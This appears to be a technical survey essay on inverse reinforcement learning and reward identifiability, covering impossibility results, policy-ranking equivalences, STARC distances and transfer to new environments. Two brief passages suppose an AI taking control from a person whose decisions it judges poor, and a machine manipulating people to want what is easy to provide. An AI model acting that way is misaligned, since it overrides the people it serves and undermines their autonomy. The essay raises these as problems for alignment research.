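V has dropped out, so whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the full range under at least one of R and −R. If R is the reward with the widest range, this is half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the commuter dislikes tolls and the city has abolished them. The bridge is then 10 points better than the river road, or 10 points worse if her reward is the negative. A machine that always takes the bridge could lose 10 points a morning. The safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses an average of 5 points a morning in either case. This bound applies to the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is.

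### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists regularly face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't solve the problem here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
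2. Anyone who has the policy can build the first three pairs in the table with a few more lines, such as a loop that finds the highest-scoring action. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing the planner and negating the reward also takes only a few symbols, so the fourth pair is about as simple as the real one.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. One could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single "0", but the designer would already need to know which pair is true. Penalising programs that run slowly doesn't exclude the absurd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't exclude them either, because an absurd pair can use the made-up reward in some situations and the indifferent planner in others.

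Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so choosing the simplest pair would rule it out. A true account of a person has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, which suggests that there is no simple way to infer the answer from behaviour.

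This part of the argument is weaker. The true pair may be very complex without being more complex than the behaviour. If people act as they do because they pursue goals in flawed ways, the shortest program that generates their behaviour might contain the true planner and reward. Each of the first three absurd pairs would then be longer than the true one, because it would have to include that program and add something to it. But it would be longer by only a few symbols, and the negative of the true pair might be no longer at all. Engineers often write costs to minimise where economists write utilities to maximise, and neither convention is simpler. The proved part of the argument is therefore enough to show that a machine needs some reason other than simplicity to believe that people are trying to get what they want and not to avoid it.

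### How much a few assumptions can do

Because people infer each other's values every day and often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rewards and planners that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number would allow a machine to infer the rest from data. In a later essay, *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong rejects both the claim that the theorem is irrelevant in practice and the claim that it shows nobody can ever know what anyone wants. The important question is how much has to be assumed beyond the observed behaviour.

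In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people need to label only a few examples, such as one case of a bias and one of a genuine preference. An algorithm could then learn from everything people have written about motives, including psychology papers and novels. Without the labels, it has no reason to take such texts at face value, because the theorem applies to writing as much as to any other behaviour. It could explain a confession of weakness as a rational move by someone who benefits from confessing, much as voters discount a dishonest politician's speech.

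In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong argues that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having a taste for something, while racial bias and hindsight bias resemble neither. An algorithm would sort the labelled cases correctly but go wrong elsewhere, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help. Language models provide some support for the optimistic scenario. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that models trained to imitate human text appear to learn how people use value-laden words. This makes it much easier to give a machine our usual assumptions about motives, but it doesn't show that they are right about Bob.

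How someone reaches a decision can also be evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand and calling an opponent who is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and expect, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and expect to lose because the opponent is betting so confidently. These two rewards are opposites, but both fit the call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether she was calculating odds or watching her opponent's face. With a human brain, however, they would first have to establish which activity represents the cards and which represents the face.

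Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the impossibility result and avoid it by using a different kind of data. They collect behaviour from tasks whose rewards they know, and train a neural network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the network makes the best inference possible from the behaviour, without anyone having to specify how the behaviour arises. In their robotics experiments, the network inferred rewards even from arbitrarily bad demonstrations, as accurately as was possible from those demonstrations.

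The guarantee holds only if the training rewards are correct and the people who later use the system behave in the same way as those in the training data. When a robot arm has to reach for a target, the experimenter knows the correct reward because they chose the target. Nobody knows Bob's reward in this way, so a researcher who labels his smoking as a mistake is assuming what the method was supposed to find out. The method is therefore a good way to extend judgements that people can make confidently, but it doesn't replace them.

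Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the more general assumption of resource rationality, that people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This assumption excludes the anti-rational planner but still allows for mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, but they thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats human goals as roughly those of evolution. The objection about evolution applies only if evolution defines good use of mental effort. The difficulty of carrying out the idea is harder to dismiss, because someone still has to decide how much of Bob's smoking is a sensible habit.

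Weak assumptions can be enough to find the right action but not the reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who starts out making mistakes and learns from experience. They assume only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where the person repeatedly faces the same choice, a machine can guess that the person's latest action is the best one. If at most 1 point can be lost on any step, the machine's guesses lose at most 1 point more in total than the person does.

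Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the sizes of the rewards under this assumption. For some learners, the total error grows in proportion to time. A commuter who never slips, for example, shows which road is better but not by how much. If her choices instead settle into the noisily optimal pattern with a known β, the observer can recover the sizes up to a constant. But the successful guess under the weaker assumption is just delayed imitation. It ends in good decisions only if the person does, which rules out Bob, who is defined as never learning.

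### Wanting something for the sake of something else

Even with the right planner, a learner can mistake what people want as a means for what they want for its own sake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she actually wants to avoid the flu. The inferred reward predicts her visit to the clinic but not, for instance, whether she would want a new drug that prevents flu.

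de Font-Reaulx argues that this structure also makes values easier to learn. Most people have never had a chance to show how they feel about a scorpion in the bedroom, yet anyone can predict it from the fact that they value their health. A machine that knew why people want things could make similar inferences about new technologies or disasters for which there is no behaviour to observe. This is a good answer to the worry that human values are too varied to learn from a limited sample. It doesn't tell the machine which actions are mistakes, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an assistant should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

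*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a person judges each situation by everything it is likely to lead to, but the learning algorithm treats those judgements as rewards for the situation itself. The policy that is best by the learned reward is severely misaligned with the person's real one, even when means and ends are only slightly confused. One constructed example can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a nearly correct reward can still lead to severely misaligned behaviour.

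### Asking the person

A natural reply to the case of Bob is to look at what he would choose if he thought about it properly. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this idea, which is based on the premise that people's decisions tend to be closer to their values when they have spent more time on them, consulted experts or tried out the options. If this is right, predicting what people would choose after reflection is enough to learn their values. Steinhardt and Evans add that it is still difficult to turn the idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

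Christiano's argument still applies to this reply, because his table already includes whatever Bob would choose after a month of reflection. The table doesn't mark those entries as more trustworthy than the others, so someone has to add that assumption and decide what counts as reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which some people changed their minds about a puzzle of rational choice after researchers argued with them, so the result of reflection can depend on who leads it. Still, assuming that choices made after reflection are more trustworthy is modest compared with assuming a full list of human biases, and few people would reject it outright.

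In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Beliefs and preferences should be the same in both cases, so differences between the two must come from bias. This would work for a smoker who wishes he could stop, but not for one in denial, because the same bias affects both his actions and his approval.

Another approach is to build a machine that never assumes it knows the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both are scored by the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and updates its beliefs as it watches the human. If it sees someone reach for coffee in the morning, it learns to fetch coffee for them, not to want coffee itself. Both players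 gain when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so her best action considered alone is to make two staples. But a robot that takes this as an ordinary demonstration learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a hint that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each. These are worth 50 to her, a gain of 4.1 over the 90 staples, compared with the 0.02 she gave up on her own items.

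When both players act as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, the range in which a mixed total is worth more than 92 items of one kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to expect people not to demonstrate optimally, because good teachers exaggerate. This improves on methods that treat the person as unaware of being watched.

However, the game assumes that the human knows the reward and that the robot has a correct account of how the human's actions depend on it. These are the hardest things to obtain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found in simulation that the robot's performance varied with how rational it expected the human to be. If the robot expects Bob to be roughly rational, every cigarette he smokes makes it more certain that he values smoking, and it loses the uncertainty that was meant to keep it cautious.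 Uncertainty about the reward is therefore valuable only if the robot is also uncertain about the planner. The robot can ask Bob what he values, but his answer is also behaviour, and the robot needs some reason to believe or doubt it.

A robot that recognised Bob's irrationality might not defer to him either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that served a person's preferences as well as possible would take control from them whenever their decisions were poor enough. Most people would object, presumably because they value making their own decisions, and the machine would have to learn that value too.

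### Whether there is a true reward to find

All of these replies assume that the person has a true reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have one. A reward function scores each step separately, so it can't easily express preferences that depend on what happened earlier, such as a wish to keep a promise. It also implies that any two outcomes are comparable. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. They also cite experiments indicating that people have such gaps in their preferences.

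Standard methods hide these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that researchers often force people to choose between options they can't compare. It describes evidence that people then discard the clearly worse options and choose among the rest by some secondary criterion, often partly at random. Suppose the would-be emigrant chooses each country half the time. The usual formula for noisy comparisons implies that the two are equally good, so a slightly higher salary in one should make it the better option. But someone who can't compare freedom with security probably still can't after a small pay rise.

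People's preferences also change. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning and training on human comparisons both assume that a single objective can represent what people want and that its authority stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that even with perfect reward learning, there might be some preference changes that no single reward can express unless the description of each situation includes the person's whole history. It also finds no convincing proposal for closing the gap between learned and true rewards on a large scale.

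This matters most when the machine itself can change people. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider manipulative advertising that leads people to buy a product. All the behaviour fits two accounts. Either the advertiser changed people's reward and then served the new one, or their reward is unchanged and the advertiser damaged their ability to pursue it. A machine that assigns even a small probability to the first account may have an incentive to make people want something very easy to provide.

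Critics draw different conclusions from these doubts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to economic theory, and points out that this aligns machines with human values only if the theory's assumptions are correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks and to situations where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. In other cases, they want machines to follow standards that suit the machine's social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate.

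That proposal is nearly as modest as narrow value learning, but it doesn't return to copying behaviour, since a good assistant still has to tell Bob's mistakes from his wishes. Christiano's argument also still holds, because it requires only some reasonable representation of what a person wants, not a single reward. He suspected that cognitive scientists might reply that the question wasn't well defined. Richer representations could express promises and incomparable goods, but they make inference harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If a utility function may depend in any way on the whole sequence of purchases, the data can't distinguish a person who prefers apples from one who values only that exact sequence.

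## The view that the reward must match only in ways the use can detect

On this view, how closely a learned reward must match the true one depends on which rewards the data can't rule out and on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They ask which rewards can't be told apart using a given source of data, and whether the intended use would give the same result with all of them. If it would, a designer can use any reward that fits the data.

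### A test for data and uses

The data source is a function f that takes a reward and returns the data a person with that reward would produce. For the commuter, f might return how often she takes each road while the toll is in place. Rewards that would produce the same data form a group, and even unlimited data can identify only which group contains the true reward, not which reward in that group is the true one.

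Write g for the use, a function that takes a reward and returns what the user wants from it, such as a forecast or a policy. It also sorts rewards into groups, because many different rewards give the same forecast. The data suffice for the use if, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⇒ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In words, whenever two rewards would produce the same data, they must also give the same result in use.

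While the bridge has a toll, f groups a dislike of tolls with a liking for the river. The data pass the test if g forecasts next week's trips on the same roads, but fail if g forecasts trips once the bridge is free. The two rewards then give different forecasts, and one such pair is enough to fail the test.

Most uses fall between two extremes, imitating a person and learning exactly what that person values. For pure imitation, g is the same function as f, so the test can't fail. For learning exactly what the commuter values, g returns the reward itself, so the test fails if more than one reward fits the data.

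If a complete record of the commuter's policy doesn't distinguish two rewards, then nothing computed from that record, such as her average number of tolls, will distinguish them either.

### Differences that never affect the ranking of policies

Some rewards differ at every step and still agree about every policy. The best-known case is potential shaping, which adds an amount to the reward and later takes it away again. To shape a reward R₁, choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, called its potential, with zero for situations in which the task is over. The shaped reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′ is

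R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the commuter's town has only three places: her home, a bakery and her office. From home she can drive to the office or the bakery, and from the bakery she can drive to the office or back home. Her journey ends at the office. Let γ be 0.9 per step, and let the potentials be 4 at home, 10 at the bakery and 0 at the office. Shaping then turns someone who likes getting to the office into someone who loves the bakery and hates to leave it:

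| Step | Likes the office | Loves the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 6 | 6 + 0 − 4 = 2 |
| Home to bakery | 2 | 2 + 9 − 4 = 7 |
| Bakery to office | 5 | 5 + 0 − 10 = −5 |
| Bakery to home | −2 | −2 + 3.6 − 10 = −8.4 |

These look like two very different people, but the discounted totals show that they agree about what to do:

| Policy, starting from home | Likes the office | Loves the bakery |
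|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the office | 6 | 2 |
| Stop at the bakery, then drive to the office | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Drive back and forth for ever | 1.05 | −2.95 |

Every total falls by exactly 4, the potential of her home. Arriving at the bakery adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10 points, which the discount reduces to 9, so the two cancel. The same happens at every later stop, so only the potential of her home remains. The total for a policy that chooses at random is an average over routes, so it also falls by 4. The two rewards therefore rank all policies alike, so a machine that drives her around this town can use either.

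The rewards for chance outcomes can also change harmlessly if their average stays the same. The toll bridge has a one-in-ten risk of a jam, and the commuter's average score for driving time across it is −20. A driver who scores a clear crossing at −10 and a jam at −110 has the same average, 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−110) = −20. Nobody can choose whether there will be a jam, so every policy has the same average score for both drivers. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next situations s′.

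Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

A use that needs only the best policy can tolerate more error in the reward. Suppose the commuter likes the office, but a learner has wrongly inferred that she hates the direct road and scores it at −10 instead of 6. Stopping at the bakery and then driving to the office is still the best policy, so a machine that finds it loses nothing. But the learned reward now ranks driving back and forth for ever above driving straight to work. Reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy, and a machine that found only the second best would never get her to the office. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

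### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues used these changes to work out exactly what several common data sources leave undetermined about the reward. The table assumes that the learned reward will be used in the environment where it was learned, and that the observer knows β.

| Data | What the data leave open | Enough for the best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
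| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Almost never |
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete behaviours | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting points, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of behaviours of any length | Rewards for impossible steps only | Yes | Yes |
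| Noiseless comparisons of behaviours of any length | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order and sign of the rewards for single steps | Not always | Not always |

Most of these sources are enough to find the best policy, because it depends only on which action is best in each situation, and optimal behaviour shows that. Noisily optimal behaviour also shows how much better some actions are than others, which is enough to rank the other policies. Behaviour that follows the maximum causal entropy model leaves the same changes to the reward undetected as noisily optimal behaviour does.

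The "yes" for optimal behaviour depends on how people act when they are indifferent. Skalse and colleagues assume that someone with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. Under this assumption, a commuter who always takes the river road must prefer it, which rules out the reward of zero everywhere that troubled Ng and Russell. But people often stick to one of two equally good roads out of habit. If the observer allows for this, the zero reward fits her trips again, and a machine that adopted it might take the bridge even though she hates tolls. Skalse and Abate prove that under any other rule for breaking ties, optimal behaviour does not reveal enough about the reward to determine which policies are optimal.

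Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because the error rate shows how much better one option is. With β = 1, someone who chooses x over y 73% of the time values x about 1 point more, and someone who chooses x 95% of the time values it about 3 points more. A person who never errs would choose x 100% of the time in both cases, so the observer would learn which option is better but not by how much.

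The size of the gap between outcomes matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the commuter will make just one trip, and she ranks a clear bridge above the river road and the river road above a jammed bridge. If her scores are −10, −15 and −20, the bridge averages −11 and is the better choice. If they are −10, −15 and −100, the bridge averages −19 and she should take the river road. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which route is better. It would be enough if she knew which outcome each route would bring, because she could choose the one she likes best. With several trips, she could also compare a clear crossing followed by a jam with two trips along the river, and her preference would reveal something about the sizes of the gaps. This helps to explain why the last row of the table depends on the environment.

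One remedy is to ask her directly whether she would rather take the river road or gamble on a bridge with a one-in-ten risk of a jam. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons between gambles determine the reward except for its scale, shaping with equal potentials at all starting points, and the rewards for steps nobody can reach. Another remedy is to combine sources. Two sources together always leave less undetermined than either does alone, provided neither contains all the information in the other. Here, the observer could use both her ranking and the road she is seen to take.

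### How far apart two rewards are

A learned reward will almost never belong to exactly the right group. Earlier work by Skalse and others also showed that if two rewards rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, then some change of policy raises the total under one reward and lowers it under the other. A test that required identical rankings would reject nearly every learned reward, including very good ones, so researchers need a way to measure how far off a reward is.

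*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work as a way to compare them. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes every number but no decision, while a tiny reward and its negative have nearly the same numbers but lead to opposite decisions. Checking the learned reward on held-out data isn't enough either, because a machine that maximises the reward will seek out situations the data didn't cover.

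Their alternative, the STARC distance, has three steps:

1. Remove the differences that come from shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose any reference policy and compute how much better or worse each action is than following that policy.
2. Divide the resulting numbers by their overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results. In the version that Skalse and Abate use as their standard, it runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 1 for exact opposites.

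Suppose the reference policy in the three-place town is to drive straight to the office from anywhere. For the commuter who likes the office, a detour to the bakery is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 − 6 = 0.5 points, and returning home from the bakery is worth −2 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = −1.6. For the commuter who loves the bakery, the detour is worth 7 − 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 and the return home −8.4 + 0.9 × 2 + 5 = −1.6. The distance between the two commuters' rewards is zero, as it should be.

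The main result concerns regret. Suppose a designer replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under the learned reward. If J(π) is the value of a policy under the true reward, the loss satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (best J − worst J) × distance

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form: for any two rewards, some replacement loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

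Those factors can matter a great deal. Suppose again that the commuter likes the office. If the distance is half the straight-line distance in step 3, the mistaken reward that scores the direct road at −10 is about 0.25 from her true reward. A reward that slightly overrates the direct road, at 7 instead of 6, is about 0.45 from it. Yet a designer who relied on the first could lose up to 97% of the range between her best and worst policies, while one who relied on the second could lose at most 17%. A distance close to zero is reassuring, but comparing two moderate distances doesn't show which reward is safer.

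STARC still improves on its predecessors, EPIC and DARD. EPIC ignores the dynamics, and its guarantee covers only the policies that are optimal for each reward. DARD takes the dynamics into account but has no proven bound on regret. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, STARC distances could track worst-case regret much more closely than either. But computing a STARC distance requires knowing the true reward, which is possible in a proof or in a simulation whose designer wrote the reward, but not for a real commuter.

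Theorists can measure how far apart the rewards in one group can be. Skalse and Abate show that the greatest distance is zero for noisily optimal behaviour. For optimal behaviour it is above zero, and they expect it to be large in most environments, though they didn't calculate its size.

### Acting when the compatible rewards disagree

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test of Skalse and colleagues is all or nothing. For example, two rewards might fit the data, one giving options A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the other giving them 0.9, 1 and 0. The two rewards have different best options, so the data fail the test. But someone who chooses A loses at most 0.1 points.

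They therefore describe a use by a loss L(R, x), which says how bad it would be to choose x if R were the true reward. For a machine that has to choose a policy, the loss is its regret. They then recommend the choice whose largest loss, over all the rewards that fit the data, is as small as possible:

choose x to minimise max L(R, x) over all compatible R

The largest loss that remains measures how uninformative the data are for that use. In the example, the best choice is to pick A ten times out of eleven and B otherwise, which loses at most 0.09 on average. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing A and B equally often, but that seems to be a slip, since it would lose half a point if the reward that favours A were true.

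The commuter's case shows the rule at higher stakes. Suppose the city has abolished the toll, and the observer knows from the commuter's earlier slips that her dislike of tolls and her liking for the view add up to 15 points, and that neither is negative. The river road is now somewhere between 10 points worse than the bridge and 5 points better. A machine that relied on one compatible reward might always take the river road and lose 10 points a morning. Always taking the bridge could lose 5 points a morning. Taking the bridge on two mornings out of three loses an average of at most 3.3, however the 15 points are divided.

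Lazzati and Metelli tested the approach on a simulated driver, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a three-lane road. They estimated how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the correct value was 0.39. They gave their algorithm one demonstration and five comparisons, and the rewards that fitted this feedback implied values from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by 1.64. Because the range included both negative and positive values, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers, and an algorithm that returned a single compatible reward would not have shown this.

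Imitation learning had in effect used the same rule for years. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy that stays close to the demonstrator's performance under the least favourable weights, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that this is a worst-case choice. But the rule can be too cautious, because it gives an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. An observer who thought every division of the 15 points equally likely would expect the free bridge to be 2.5 points better and would take it every morning. The rule also helps little when the data allow both a reward and its negative, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the safest choice is then a coin toss.

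### Forecasts without payoffs in economics

Economists reached a very similar position through dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart to IRL. They call the reward a "payoff", and they call a question about conditions nobody has observed a "counterfactual". A counterfactual is "identified" if all the payoffs that fit the data give the same answer. This is the same test that Skalse and colleagues use.

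*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) starts from a model in which people choose among A actions in each of X situations, so there are A × X payoffs to find. The choice probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the data supply only (A − 1) × X independent numbers. This leaves X payoffs free, however much data there are. Researchers usually fix these by assumption, for example by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every situation.

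Some predictions are the same whatever researchers assume about the payoffs. The data determine how people will respond if a policy adds a known amount to payoffs, or if it removes an option without altering how the remaining situations follow one another. In general, they don't determine the response to a percentage change in an unknown payoff, to changed dynamics, or to giving one group the payoffs of another. For the commuter, roadworks that add 8 minutes to the river road take a known 8 points off its value, so it goes from 5 points ahead to 3 points behind, however the 15 points divide between toll and view. Halving the toll, by contrast, could be worth anything from 0 to 7.5 points to her.

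Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated market that firms enter and leave to show how wrong answers to the second kind of question can be. The data don't separately determine the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value on leaving, so researchers often set one of them to zero. Models that set either the fixed cost or the scrap value to zero reproduce the original market perfectly, but they can mispredict the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. If fixed costs are set to zero, operating looks very profitable, so entry costs and scrap values must be high to explain why more firms don't enter and stay. The subsidy then looks huge, and the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. If the scrap value is set to zero, estimated entry costs may even be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong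 sign.

Their other example uses real data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. In an earlier model, Scott had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added land resale prices as evidence of what owners expected to earn from the land, which led them to reject Scott's assumption. The old and new models still predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

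This strongly supports judging a learned reward by its use. Scott's payoffs were wrong if resale prices are a fair measure of expected earnings, but they were still good enough to forecast the effect of crop prices. A government could not have told from the model's fit to past planting that it shouldn't use the model for the fertiliser tax. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that even a correct forecast of behaviour may not be enough to calculate how much people gain or lose.

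In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, the economists Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) note that only a narrow set of counterfactual questions can be answered exactly from the data. For the rest, they compute the range of answers allowed by all payoffs that fit the data, and show how mild assumptions gradually shrink it. For the toll cut, a researcher would report that the river road ends up between 5 points ahead and 2.5 behind. If the researcher could also assume that the toll bothers the commuter at least as much as the view pleases her, the range would shrink to between 1.25 points ahead and 2.5 behind.

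### Unlimited data and a correct model of behaviour

Skalse and colleagues' results describe what a learner could know from unlimited data. For noisy comparisons, this means asking about each pair of behaviours so many times that the error rate is known exactly. Real studies collect far less data. If someone prefers x in 95 out of 100 answers, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 89 to 98%, and with β = 1 the gap in reward could be between 2.1 and 3.8 points. Skalse and colleagues leave open how informative each source is when data are scarce, so a source that is less informative in their table might still be the better choice for a small study.

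They also assume that the learner has the correct behavioural model, and acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal, or noisily optimal in exactly the way the formulas require. Learning from noisy comparisons depends heavily on this assumption. If the person's errors come from tiredness and are unrelated to how close the options are, the learner can't use the error rate to infer that closeness.

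The assumption also sets aside the problem of identifying which of a person's actions are mistakes. If the learner had to infer the planner as well, a use that depended on the reward alone would pass the test only if it gave the same result for every possible reward. A designer can therefore learn from the table that noisily optimal behaviour is enough to find the best policy, but not whether Bob's smoking is noisily optimal. Even with a correct model, the table's results apply only to the environment in which the learner observed the person, and for rewards learned from behaviour they can fail when the dynamics change.

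## Using a learned reward in a new environment or to train a new agent

Suppose a gamble sends people to one of two rooms at even odds. Ann scores the first room 10 and the second 0, while Ben scores them 0 and 10. The gamble is worth 5 on average to both, so they accept and refuse it in the same circumstances. If the chance of the first room rises to 90%, the gamble becomes worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Offered 6 points to stay out, Ann should now gamble and Ben should not, but an observer who saw only their choices at even odds couldn't tell which of them prefers the first room.

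Moving reward from one random outcome to another is harmless as long as the average reward stays the same. But the average depends on the odds of each outcome, so a learned reward that was good enough in one environment can fail in another where the odds differ.

### How wrong a reward can be after the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues prove that the error has no upper limit. Take any action that leads to the next situations with different probabilities in the old and new environments, and choose any number L. Some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action an average of L in the new environment. If x and y are the scores of the two rooms, the gamble has to satisfy two equations:

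0.5x + 0.5y = 5

0.9x + 0.1y = L

Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so these equations always have a solution. For L = 100, the solution is x = 123.75 and y = −113.75. A machine that learned these scores from Ann would give up almost 100 points to take a gamble that is worth 9 to her. The same construction works for every action whose probabilities changed, so a learned reward can be wrong about all of them at once.

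The theorem covers any data that an observer could compute from the long-run value of each action, which includes optimal and noisily optimal behaviour. It does not cover noisy comparisons of short behaviours, because the observer can ask Ann which room she prefers. But even these comparisons give no information about steps that were impossible in the old environment and become possible in the new one.

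Small changes in the odds do little harm unless the learned scores are extreme. Suppose every room scores between −20 and 20. If the chance of the first room rises from 50% to 51%, the gamble's average score ranges from 4.7 to 5.3 across the rewards that fit the old behaviour. At 90%, it ranges from −7 to 17.

The theorem also assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads. If the reward can depend only on the current situation and the action, gambling gets the same score whatever the outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting the reward this way amounts to assuming that the true reward has the same form, which may or may not be reasonable.

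### Rewards that depend only on the situation

A stricter assumption is that the reward depends only on the situation. Most potential shaping makes a step's reward depend on the action taken, so this assumption rules out many of the rewards that would explain the same behaviour. Amin and colleagues explored it in 2017, and later theorists cite it as one of two ways to learn a reward that transfers.

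Limiting rewards to ones that depend only on the situation doesn't always reveal which reward someone has. If Ann and Ben received their points for being in a room instead of for entering it, their rewards would meet this condition, but the two would still behave identically at even odds. To tell them apart, an observer needs to see them choose between actions that reach the same rooms with different probabilities. If a second gamble led to the first room 90% of the time, Ann would prefer it and Ben would avoid it.

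The best-known algorithm based on this assumption is adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018. Like GAIL, it trains an imitator against a discriminator, but it is meant to produce a reward that is still useful after training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes its aim as a state-only reward "disentangled from transition dynamics", and notes that Fu and colleagues tested their learned rewards on new agents and in new environments. It also cites a later IRL method by Ni and colleagues, whose rewards trained fresh agents to the demonstrator's level. This result is encouraging for IRL in general, but it doesn't test adversarial IRL, and training a fresh agent is a weaker test than changing the dynamics. Whether adversarial IRL learns transferable rewards therefore depends on whether the true reward is state-only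 and whether the demonstrator's choices were informative enough.

### Watching people in two environments

The other way is to observe the same person under different dynamics. At even odds, Ann's behaviour shows that x + y = 10. At 90%, it shows that 0.9x + 0.1y = 9. Only x = 10 and y = 0 satisfy both equations, so the observer knows her scores and can predict what she will do at any odds.

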